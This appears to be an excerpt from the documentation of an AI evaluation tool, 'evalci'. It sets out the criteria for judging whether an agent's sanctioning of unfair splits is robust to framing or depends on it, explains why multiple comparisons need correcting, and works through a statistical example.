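| Verdict | Pattern of results |
|---|---|
| Robust | The agent sanctions unfair splits more than fair ones. For every frame, the 90% interval for the change in its sanctioning rate lies inside the margin, both at equal splits and at splits away from the ceiling. The strict judge shows that the test can detect a change. |
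| Frame-dependent | For at least one frame, the 95% interval lies wholly outside the margin, and the model that separates preferences from errors attributes the change to preferences. |
| Undetermined | Anything else, including intervals that cross the margin, rates stuck at the ceiling, poor comprehension and agents that ignore the payoffs. |

Either of the first two verdicts should hold even under the least favourable assumption about refusals and unreadable answers. A verdict of "robust" applies only to the frames in the experiment, and an agent that has memorised a rule could also receive it.

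Testing more frames makes a "robust" verdict harder to reach by chance, because every comparison must pass, but it makes a "frame-dependent" verdict easier to reach by chance, because one significant result is enough. With 20 independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%, so the experimenter has to correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* applies such corrections to all the comparisons in an experiment, including those that a researcher might prefer to leave out.

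With a margin of 5 points, the opening result of 82 against 70 sanctions is undetermined because its interval, about 0 to 24 points, is partly inside the margin. The same rates from 550 independent trials per label would give an interval of 7 to 17, which is entirely outside the margin. If those 550 answers came from ten unmatched paraphrases, the interval would be about −1 to 25, and the result would again be undetermined.
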